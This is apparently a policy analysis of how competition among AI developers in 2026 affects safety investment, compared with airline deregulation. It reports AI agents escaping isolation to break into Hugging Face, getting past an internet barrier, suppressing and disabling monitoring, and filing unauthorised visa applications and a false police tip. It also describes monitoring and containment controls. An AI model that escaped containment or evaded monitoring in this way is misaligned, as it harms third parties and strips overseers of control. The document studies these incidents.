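Even public dates can be a misleading measure of safety investment. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners while the government assessed what it could do. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the public release came on July 9, at least 13 days after the request. An analyst who counted those days as OpenAI's own safety investment would credit the company for a delay that the government had requested.

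The number of days also doesn't measure how much work people did. Five testers working for 30 days do 150 person-days of testing, while 50 testers working for 10 days do 500. OpenAI now tests models during training and again before employees use them for ordinary work, so a short testing period just before public release doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI did little testing.

Developers report a model's performance and the results of its safety evaluations in documents called system cards. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. That figure probably understates how often frontier developers publish safety reports, because so many releases must include a lot of less capable models.

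A system card shows which tests a company chose to describe, but not what those tests cost. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, published an 81-page card for its Hy4 model. The card's outside evaluations of the most serious risks matter more than its length, since no major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations before.

No current count of safety research papers appears to use the same definition for every frontier developer, either. A count would partly depend on what developers choose to publish. They may publish safety work to attract researchers and customers, or keep it secret to avoid helping rivals. More competition could therefore reduce the number of papers even if developers did just as much safety research.

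### Checking what companies report

Almost all these figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic has started to let outsiders check some of its claims. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

An early test of this access was a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers analyzed about 11 weeks of internal Anthropic data and interviewed employees, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.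 METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. Competition therefore makes safety investment harder to verify, whether or not it changes the amount invested.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies have given it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mills reports wider concern that evaluators and developers have close ties and share some funders.

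Some of Anthropic's figures describe how it monitors its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In August 2026 its system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so it ranks most urgent. A rise in blocked actions could mean that monitoring had improved or that the agents had become more dangerous, and a rise in reported near-collisions between aircraft is ambiguous in the same way.

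Independent ratings cover more companies. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that warns about dangers from AI. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of six areas. The industry as a whole did badly on preparing for threats to humanity's survival, as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also reports.

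These grades compare policies, transparency and governance, so a company could improve its grade by disclosing more without spending more on safety. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades would support his case. The ratings are useful for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed, but they are a poor substitute for data on the money, staff or time devoted to safety.

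### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. It now promises to delay a potentially catastrophic model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

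The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm, included a similar exception. OpenAI could loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), so this exception may change.

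These two policies are the most direct evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments, because both companies made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. They are weaker evidence about what the companies actually do. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using its exception, and Anthropic states in its securities filing that it has delayed some releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up.

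Reasons other than competition could also explain Anthropic's change. As its models became more capable, the old promise became more likely to force a pause, which would have made it harder to keep even if rivals had made no progress. A company hoping to sell shares might also have worried that investors would dislike a promise to stop work.

The new condition fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a developer with a clear lead may prefer to pause. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and in a close race it could nearly always decide that its lead was too small to justify a pause.

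Anthropic's conduct since then has been mixed. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Two months later METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a year earlier, it does not show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's appeal. Mowshowitz concludes from the securities filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build self-improving AI.

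The July safety index found that other leading developers had also quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Krishan reports that some had reversed their bans on military use. Those reversals may owe more to government demand than to competition between developers, and a ban on military use is different from spending on safety research.

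### Researchers who resigned

Several safety researchers have left AI developers in protest or with public warnings. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and wrote in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril." In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI threatened humanity.

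The State of AI points out that Coxon left shortly before Anthropic, which bankers had valued at up to $2 trillion, expected to publish its plans to sell shares. Employees might fear that public investors will demand more speed. The approaching sale also guaranteed attention for a warning, so it might explain the timing of Coxon's warning better than the motive. Another possible reason is the growing capability of new models, which could alarm a researcher even if the company's safety budget had not changed.

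Resignations show what some well-informed people believed, but they are a poor measure of safety investment. People who leave with a warning get far more attention than people who quietly stay or join. Without a count of safety staff, nobody can tell whether safety staff leave more often than other employees. Departures do reduce a company's safety staff, at least until it replaces the people who left.

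### Pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a developer in a race will still give up time for safety. It slowed its own work several times in 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened first |
|---|---|---|
| August | Stopped part of the training of its newest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run | Its models broke into another company's systems in July, and a coming model showed signs of critical hacking ability |
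| September 20 to October 1 | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research agent got past a barrier to the internet |
| September 28 | Announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised security concerns |

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this incident and the new model's hacking ability as reasons for changing course. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety.

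*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a September incident in which an OpenAI agent working on a training task found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The company stopped the task about two and a half hours into the investigation, then spent 11 days finding the cause and adding two independent barriers.

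OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar." According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Safety and product quality overlap here, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its permissions.

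All three decisions followed an incident or a warning sign. They show that competition did not stop OpenAI from accepting some delay, but they do not show that competition caused it to invest more. Each also has other possible explanations:

- OpenAI may have wanted to limit its exposure to lawsuits after the break-in.
- The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.
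- OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A pause in training costs less if customers can use the idle chips.
- The company may have needed to rebuild trust before selling shares. However, it put off its share offering until after 2026 while it worked on safety, which suggests that it was willing to accept a cost.

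The delays were also short. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after it announced the August pause. Gan's estimate of the effect of delay in a race implies that an 11-day pause would reduce a developer's expected payoff by about 1 percent.

OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs" but would be worth it, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI has an interest in emphasizing these costs because they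 support its proposal that every developer follow the same rules.

OpenAI has also made lasting changes. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company admitted that it could not yet make these documents as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

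Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating models from the internet and monitoring everything they do, because it does not yet trust training alone to make them safe. It uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of this isolation. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of someone ordering a halt. The two and a half hours in September included the time people spent investigating and deciding, so the two figures are not comparable.

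These controls are safety investment if OpenAI operates them as it describes, since they use staff and computing power and slow down research. But the company has not published what they cost, so outsiders cannot compare that spending with its spending on capability. New laws may also explain some of the changes. OpenAI (2026) had already published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union.

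Chinese developers have also become more careful, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to test whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages. These companies were competing hard with each other and with American developers. But Chinese officials had recently announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, so the companies may have been preparing for regulation.

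### Whether buyers and employees reward safety

Competition could increase safety investment if customers preferred safer developers. The clearest example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Yet Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the next few days.

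One large buyer punished Anthropic for its restrictions, while many small customers seemed to reward it. Passengers avoided the DC-10 only briefly after its 1989 crash, and these users' support for Anthropic may have been brief too. They were also reacting to a widely reported political dispute, and may not notice or care how much a company spends on testing.

Demand for OpenAI's products does not seem to have collapsed after the Hugging Face break-in, and by September the company had more demand for Astra than it could comfortably serve. Demand might have been even higher without the break-in, but a developer looking at those sales would see little sign that accidents reduce demand. Mills reports that some buyers regard open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a safer alternative. If so, buyers who care about safety may disagree about which developer to buy from.

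Employees may have more influence. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers at a company meeting, after resignations and warnings from former researchers. Thorbecke describes pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI from employees who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Like airline pilots, these employees can see risks that customers cannot. But Rose's warning about well-paid airline workers also applies to them, because those who own shares in a company that may soon be worth trillions of dollars have a strong reason to accept some danger and stay.

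### A comparison that would isolate competition

To isolate the effect of competition, an analyst could compare how the same developer behaves before and after a rival releases a stronger model. A simple version is:

T = a + b × R + c × X

T is the number of days a developer spends testing a model. R is 1 if a rival released a stronger model in the previous 30 days and 0 otherwise. X stands for other influences, such as the model's capability, recent incidents and government requests. The term a is a fixed effect for each developer, like those Rose used for airlines. If b were −10, developers would cut testing by 10 days after a rival's release. The same equation would work if T measured safety staff or the share of computing power used for safety.

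Nobody seems to have made this comparison for safety, but *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) makes a similar one for capability. It covers 106 releases by 12 developers and uses ratings from a public leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. Developers seem to work hardest in the categories where they are behind. A developer's next main model gained about half a point more in a category for each additional point by which the developer had trailed its best rival there.

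Part of that result comes from errors in the ratings. If bad luck makes an old model's rating too low, both its gap to its rival and the next model's improvement look too large. The study uses individual votes to estimate how large this effect is. A safety study would face a similar problem, because a developer that had just done an unusually long round of testing would probably do a shorter one next time, whatever its rivals did.

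There are probably enough releases to detect a large effect. Suppose testing takes an average of 60 days, with a standard deviation of 30, and half of all releases closely follow a rival's. With 106 releases, an analyst would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 days between those releases and the others. With only the 31 releases that came with safety reports, the difference would have to be about 30 days, or half the average, for the same chance of detection. AI developers release models far more often than airlines have fatal crashes, so the lack of published testing times is a bigger obstacle than random variation.

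Timing is a harder problem, because developers can often guess when a rival is about to release a model and may cut their testing beforehand. A technical advance or a frightening incident can also affect every company at once. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even in a controlled experiment, a link between one player's choice and the rival's next move need not be causal, because each player's position depends on everything both have done before.

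Government restrictions might offer a cleaner test. The U.S. government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking ability, and later asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Each restriction briefly weakened one competitor for reasons unrelated to its rivals' safety budgets. If competition shortens testing, those rivals should have tested for longer while the restriction lasted. They might also have done so for fear of being restricted next, so an analyst would have to compare developers that the government was likely to target with those it was not.

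OpenAI's pauses raise the opposite question of whether rivals slow down when one developer does. METR's study of Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October and overlapped with both pauses. A week-by-week record of Anthropic's research could show whether the company slowed down, sped up or kept the same pace during the pauses, but METR published only a comparison with the year before.

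## Deciding which transport findings carry over to AI

Competition among airlines rose sharply after 1978, and economists found no clear break in the accident trend. The airline record might therefore suggest that AI developers can compete hard without becoming more dangerous. That conclusion follows only if the conditions that kept airlines careful also hold for AI. There are at least five:

| Condition | How far it held for US airlines |
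|---|---|
| A regulator enforces minimum safety standards | The FAA certified and inspected airlines, though it neglected routine inspections in the early 1980s |
| Outsiders can see failures, count them and trace them to a firm | Crashes were public, and the NTSB investigated and counted them |
| The firm pays for much of the harm | Airlines paid for aircraft, compensation and higher premiums, and lost some passengers |
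| Firms compete mainly on price | Fares fell, and no airline could win the whole market by being first |
| One failure does limited damage | A crash could kill hundreds of people, but the industry survived and could learn from it |

### Federal oversight of AI

The FAA's minimum standards were mandatory. An airline could not fly without the agency's certificate, and in 1979 the FAA grounded every DC-10 in the country. Until after the ValuJet crash, the agency also had a legal duty to promote aviation, so it was not a fully independent regulator.

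No federal agency licenses frontier AI models. The closest equivalent to the FAA is a Commerce Department center that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact with the government. The center is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both promotes and checks the industry, as the FAA once did.

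The US government's AI safety center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic spent $10 million on computing power and infrastructure about every four hours in the second quarter of 2026. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Former officials say its staff now report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear this could let politics influence the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more money.

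In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Developers can decline, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that large developers had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

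The government can still act forcefully in an emergency. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after users reportedly got past the models' safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. The order resembles the grounding of the DC-10, but the FAA also had published standards and inspectors who checked compliance between crashes. Developers cannot learn from an occasional emergency order how much safety work is enough.

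The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. It commits six companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee that reviews the results. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

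In early December the six companies agreed to each form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

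The closest thing to a federal order is an October statement that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The White House called this "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

### Binding rules in California and Europe

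California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer can comply by publishing and following a weak framework.

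The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's second-quarter pace, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $1.4 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or recall a model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI was still testing the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face.

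AI developers therefore face some mandatory rules, and Europe's could become a serious constraint if the Commission enforces them. But these rules are still much weaker than the FAA's were in 1978. An FAA inspector could check an airline's maintenance against a detailed standard based on decades of experience, and no government has a comparable standard for containing an AI agent. This makes airline deregulation a poor guide to how competition affects safety when oversight is so limited. If anything, the airline record probably makes competition in AI look safer than it is.

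### Whether outsiders can see AI failures

Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. One reason may be that AI failures are harder to notice. An airline knows within hours that one of its planes has crashed. According to the California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company learned of the July break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

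Anthropic also took a long time to find some of its failures. Curi and colleagues report that Anthropic told the State Department in October that one of its test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so the May application went unnoticed for roughly four months. Separately, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

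The number of failures on record depends heavily on what companies disclose. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is true, public reports omitted about two-thirds of the incidents, and full disclosure would roughly triple the public count even if OpenAI's models behaved as before.

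AI agents can also interfere with the evidence. Airlines sometimes failed to report incidents, but the aircraft themselves did not interfere with flight recorders. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

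Even a complete count of AI failures would need a denominator. Accidents per departure is a useful rate because departures are fairly similar. But an AI agent's actions can range from reading a file to submitting a visa application, so failures per action would fall if companies simply gave their agents more trivial work.

Once a failure becomes known, outsiders can often learn which developer was responsible, partly because the companies admit it. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic itself reported the visa applications and confirmed the false tip. Identifying the developer would be harder with open-weight models, because anyone can modify and run them without the original developer knowing. So outsiders can usually trace known failures at the largest closed developers, but they can't reliably see or count all the failures that occur.

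### Who pays when AI causes harm

AI developers resemble trucking firms more than airlines because many of the people they could hurt are not their customers. For example, OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face was not paying OpenAI to run. Truck safety improved after deregulation in 1980, but the government was tightening enforcement at the same time.

California's lawsuit tests whether a developer must pay for this kind of harm. The state argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with exploitable flaws. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that interferes with the rights of a whole community. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and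 that since July it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, so the cost depends mostly on how a court counts violations:

| What counts as one violation | Violations by each entity | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators | 80 | $400,000 |
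| Each AI agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each user misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The two smaller penalties would be trivial for a company planning to sell shares at a multi-trillion-dollar valuation. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, but it would be hard to determine how much of OpenAI's profit came from weak containment. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

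The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is also investigating. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Such an inquiry punishes companies more for misleading the public about safety than for being unsafe, so a developer could respond by doing more safety work or by promising less. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force that negotiates with the developers, which makes it harder to judge how independently the agency will act.

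Developers may therefore pay something for the harm they cause, but nobody knows how much. Until a court decides a case like California's, a developer has to guess the value of L in the spending example, and an optimistic executive can guess low. Airlines had a much better idea of what a crash would cost them.

### Price competition and the race to be first

Airline competition lowered fares, which left less money for maintenance. AI developers also compete on price, but the reward for being first puts more pressure on them. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump has described the contest with China as one with no "second place". A developer that spends an extra month on testing might lose its lead, whereas an extra day of repairs lost an airline one plane's revenue for that day.

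This difference affects which policies would help. The FAA could require more maintenance without having to manage a race between airlines. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline share, would cut the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent if they kept racing. With a common limit on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent, and the period of most rapid progress would last 69 months instead of 18. These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, but they show why an airline-style minimum for safety spending could be too little in a race.

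Airlines paid for maintenance out of ticket revenue, so a fare war or recession almost immediately reduced the money available. Frontier developers can draw on investors as well as revenue, so the studies of struggling airlines would apply best to a developer whose investors had stopped covering its losses.

The profitable railroads in the dispute over long trains are a better comparison for a rich AI developer. But transport research offers much less evidence on how profitable firms treat safety than on what happens when firms run out of cash.

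### The size of the worst case

The worst airline accidents kill hundreds of people, but the rest of the industry survives, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. Aviation became safer partly by repeating this process for decades.

Many AI failures are small enough that developers can learn from them in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices after incidents in which agents got onto the internet or misused government websites, and nobody died. But frontier AI could also fail on a scale that leaves developers no chance to learn. Copies of one model run in many places at once and share its flaws, whereas a cracked part usually brings down one plane. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, for example.

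A good safety record is also poor evidence about very rare disasters. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would be a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the chance would be 99 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell the two risks apart, even though one is ten times the other. Economists had trouble detecting a 25 percent change in airline risk when there were two or three fatal accidents a year, and with AI catastrophes they would have no events to count until it was too late to prevent one.

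### Optimism from aviation and the case against it

For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study from the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt interviewed aviation experts to find out whether competition was pushing the industry to adopt AI recklessly. The study found little evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Extensive regulation was one reason, and companies were only beginning to experiment with AI in functions where a mistake could cause a crash.

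This is good evidence that competition does not automatically make companies careless with AI. But the companies in Hunt's study had to satisfy aviation regulators before putting a new system on an aircraft, whereas a frontier developer can release a model in the United States without anyone's approval. Hunt's study therefore supports aviation-style regulation at least as much as confidence in competition.

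A year earlier, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made the pessimistic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if they would all prefer that everyone be careful, because each fears being the only careful one. The paper also described conditions that would make cooperation easier, including more trust between companies and a smaller loss for a company that cooperates when its rivals don't.

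Events in 2026 fit much of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote policies that let them relax their precautions if rivals did not take similar ones. In September the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, but their proposals depended largely on everyone taking part. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the US government to help frontier companies coordinate and to exempt them from some antitrust rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful American developers would then write the rules for everyone.

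AI developers have sometimes done more for safety than a simple race model would predict. OpenAI paused training on its own. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These steps are encouraging, but they came after a serious break-in, while lawmakers, employees and the public were paying close attention. They are better evidence that companies respond to pressure than that competition by itself produces safety.

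### Why Rose's estimate does not apply to AI

Rose found that an airline whose operating margin was 5 percentage points lower had about 5 percent more accidents. It would be a mistake to use that figure for AI developers, partly because the airlines in Rose's data had to follow federal safety rules.

In the earlier spending example, being close to bankruptcy raised a firm's chance of an accident from 2 to 5 percent, but only to 3 percent if a rule set a minimum for safety spending. An economist who studied only regulated firms would conclude that financial distress raises the risk by 1 percentage point, although it would raise the risk by 3 points without the rule.

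Airlines also had decades of records on how engines wear out, so a manager who postponed an overhaul had some idea of the added risk. AI developers do not know how much risk a month of testing removes, and the amount may change with each new model.

The financial figures are not comparable either. If a developer lost a dollar for every dollar of revenue, a margin of −100 percent, Rose's formula would predict 2.6 times as many accidents as for a developer that broke even. The simple Poisson model in Pérez-Granja and colleagues' study, which found the opposite relationship, would predict 62 percent fewer. Neither prediction applies to AI, because such margins are far outside the normal range for airlines and AI accidents are different in kind from airline accidents.

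The same problem affects the estimates for new airlines, truck drivers' pay and railroad investment. The direction of an effect and the conditions under which it appeared can still carry over. Firms that are short of money seem to become less careful when they can cut costs unnoticed, and good inspectors can limit the damage. We can't infer from either finding how large the effect would be in AI.

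### Predictions for AI developers

The transport evidence suggests four predictions about AI, each of which could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | When it should hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker or trailing developers cut safety work first | Investors stop covering losses, or a rival pulls clearly ahead | Rich, leading developers cut testing or staff by at least as much |
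| Developers cut work that outsiders cannot see, and accidents rise later | Developers do not publish their testing time, staff or computing power | Internal records show steady safety work before a rise in accidents |
| Oversight falls behind when new developers enter | The regulator's budget does not depend on how many developers it oversees | Evaluators per developer hold steady or increase as developers multiply |
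| A visible failure raises safety spending | Outsiders can trace the failure to a developer, which then loses something | Developers spend no more after a public failure than after a similar private one |

Rose's results for small and medium airlines are the main basis for expecting weaker developers to cut safety first. But those airlines were short of money, and an AI developer can be behind while having plenty of money. The experiment with paired players found only weak evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks. Madsen's airline study suggests that developers may instead take the most risk when they are close to a goal, such as catching the leader or meeting a launch date. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause also fits the prediction poorly, because Anthropic was hardly struggling, though it may not have cut any safety work.

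The prediction about hidden cuts comes from airline maintenance, which fell as a share of costs around 1982 with no obvious rise in accidents. The auditors that developers hire under the White House accord could test it by recording safety staff, testing time and computing power every quarter, but only if they used the same definitions each time and published the results. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled and published their safety measures. Researchers would also need a consistent way to count accidents, because the White House's reporting requirement could raise the recorded number even if no more accidents occurred.

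Oversight of airlines fell behind when the number of large jet airlines more than doubled and the number of inspectors fell. The same thing may already be happening in AI. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration's plan exempts lower-cost open models. A new developer could therefore enter the market without any federal review. The exemption is not a clean test of whether oversight is falling behind, because it was a deliberate choice. A better test would be whether the government hires more evaluators as the number of capable developers grows. New FAA inspectors needed two to four years to become fully effective. If AI evaluators took that long to train, the models they learned on would be replaced long before they finished.

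OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in fit the prediction that visible failures raise safety spending. But the break-in also revealed a real danger, and OpenAI might have paused even if nobody outside the company had found out. California's lawsuit could produce the records needed to distinguish these explanations. If the state's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents and left more than 50 others undisclosed. An analyst could compare how much OpenAI tightened its controls after disclosed and undisclosed incidents of similar severity. The comparison would need to match on severity because a company probably discloses its worst failures more often than its minor ones.
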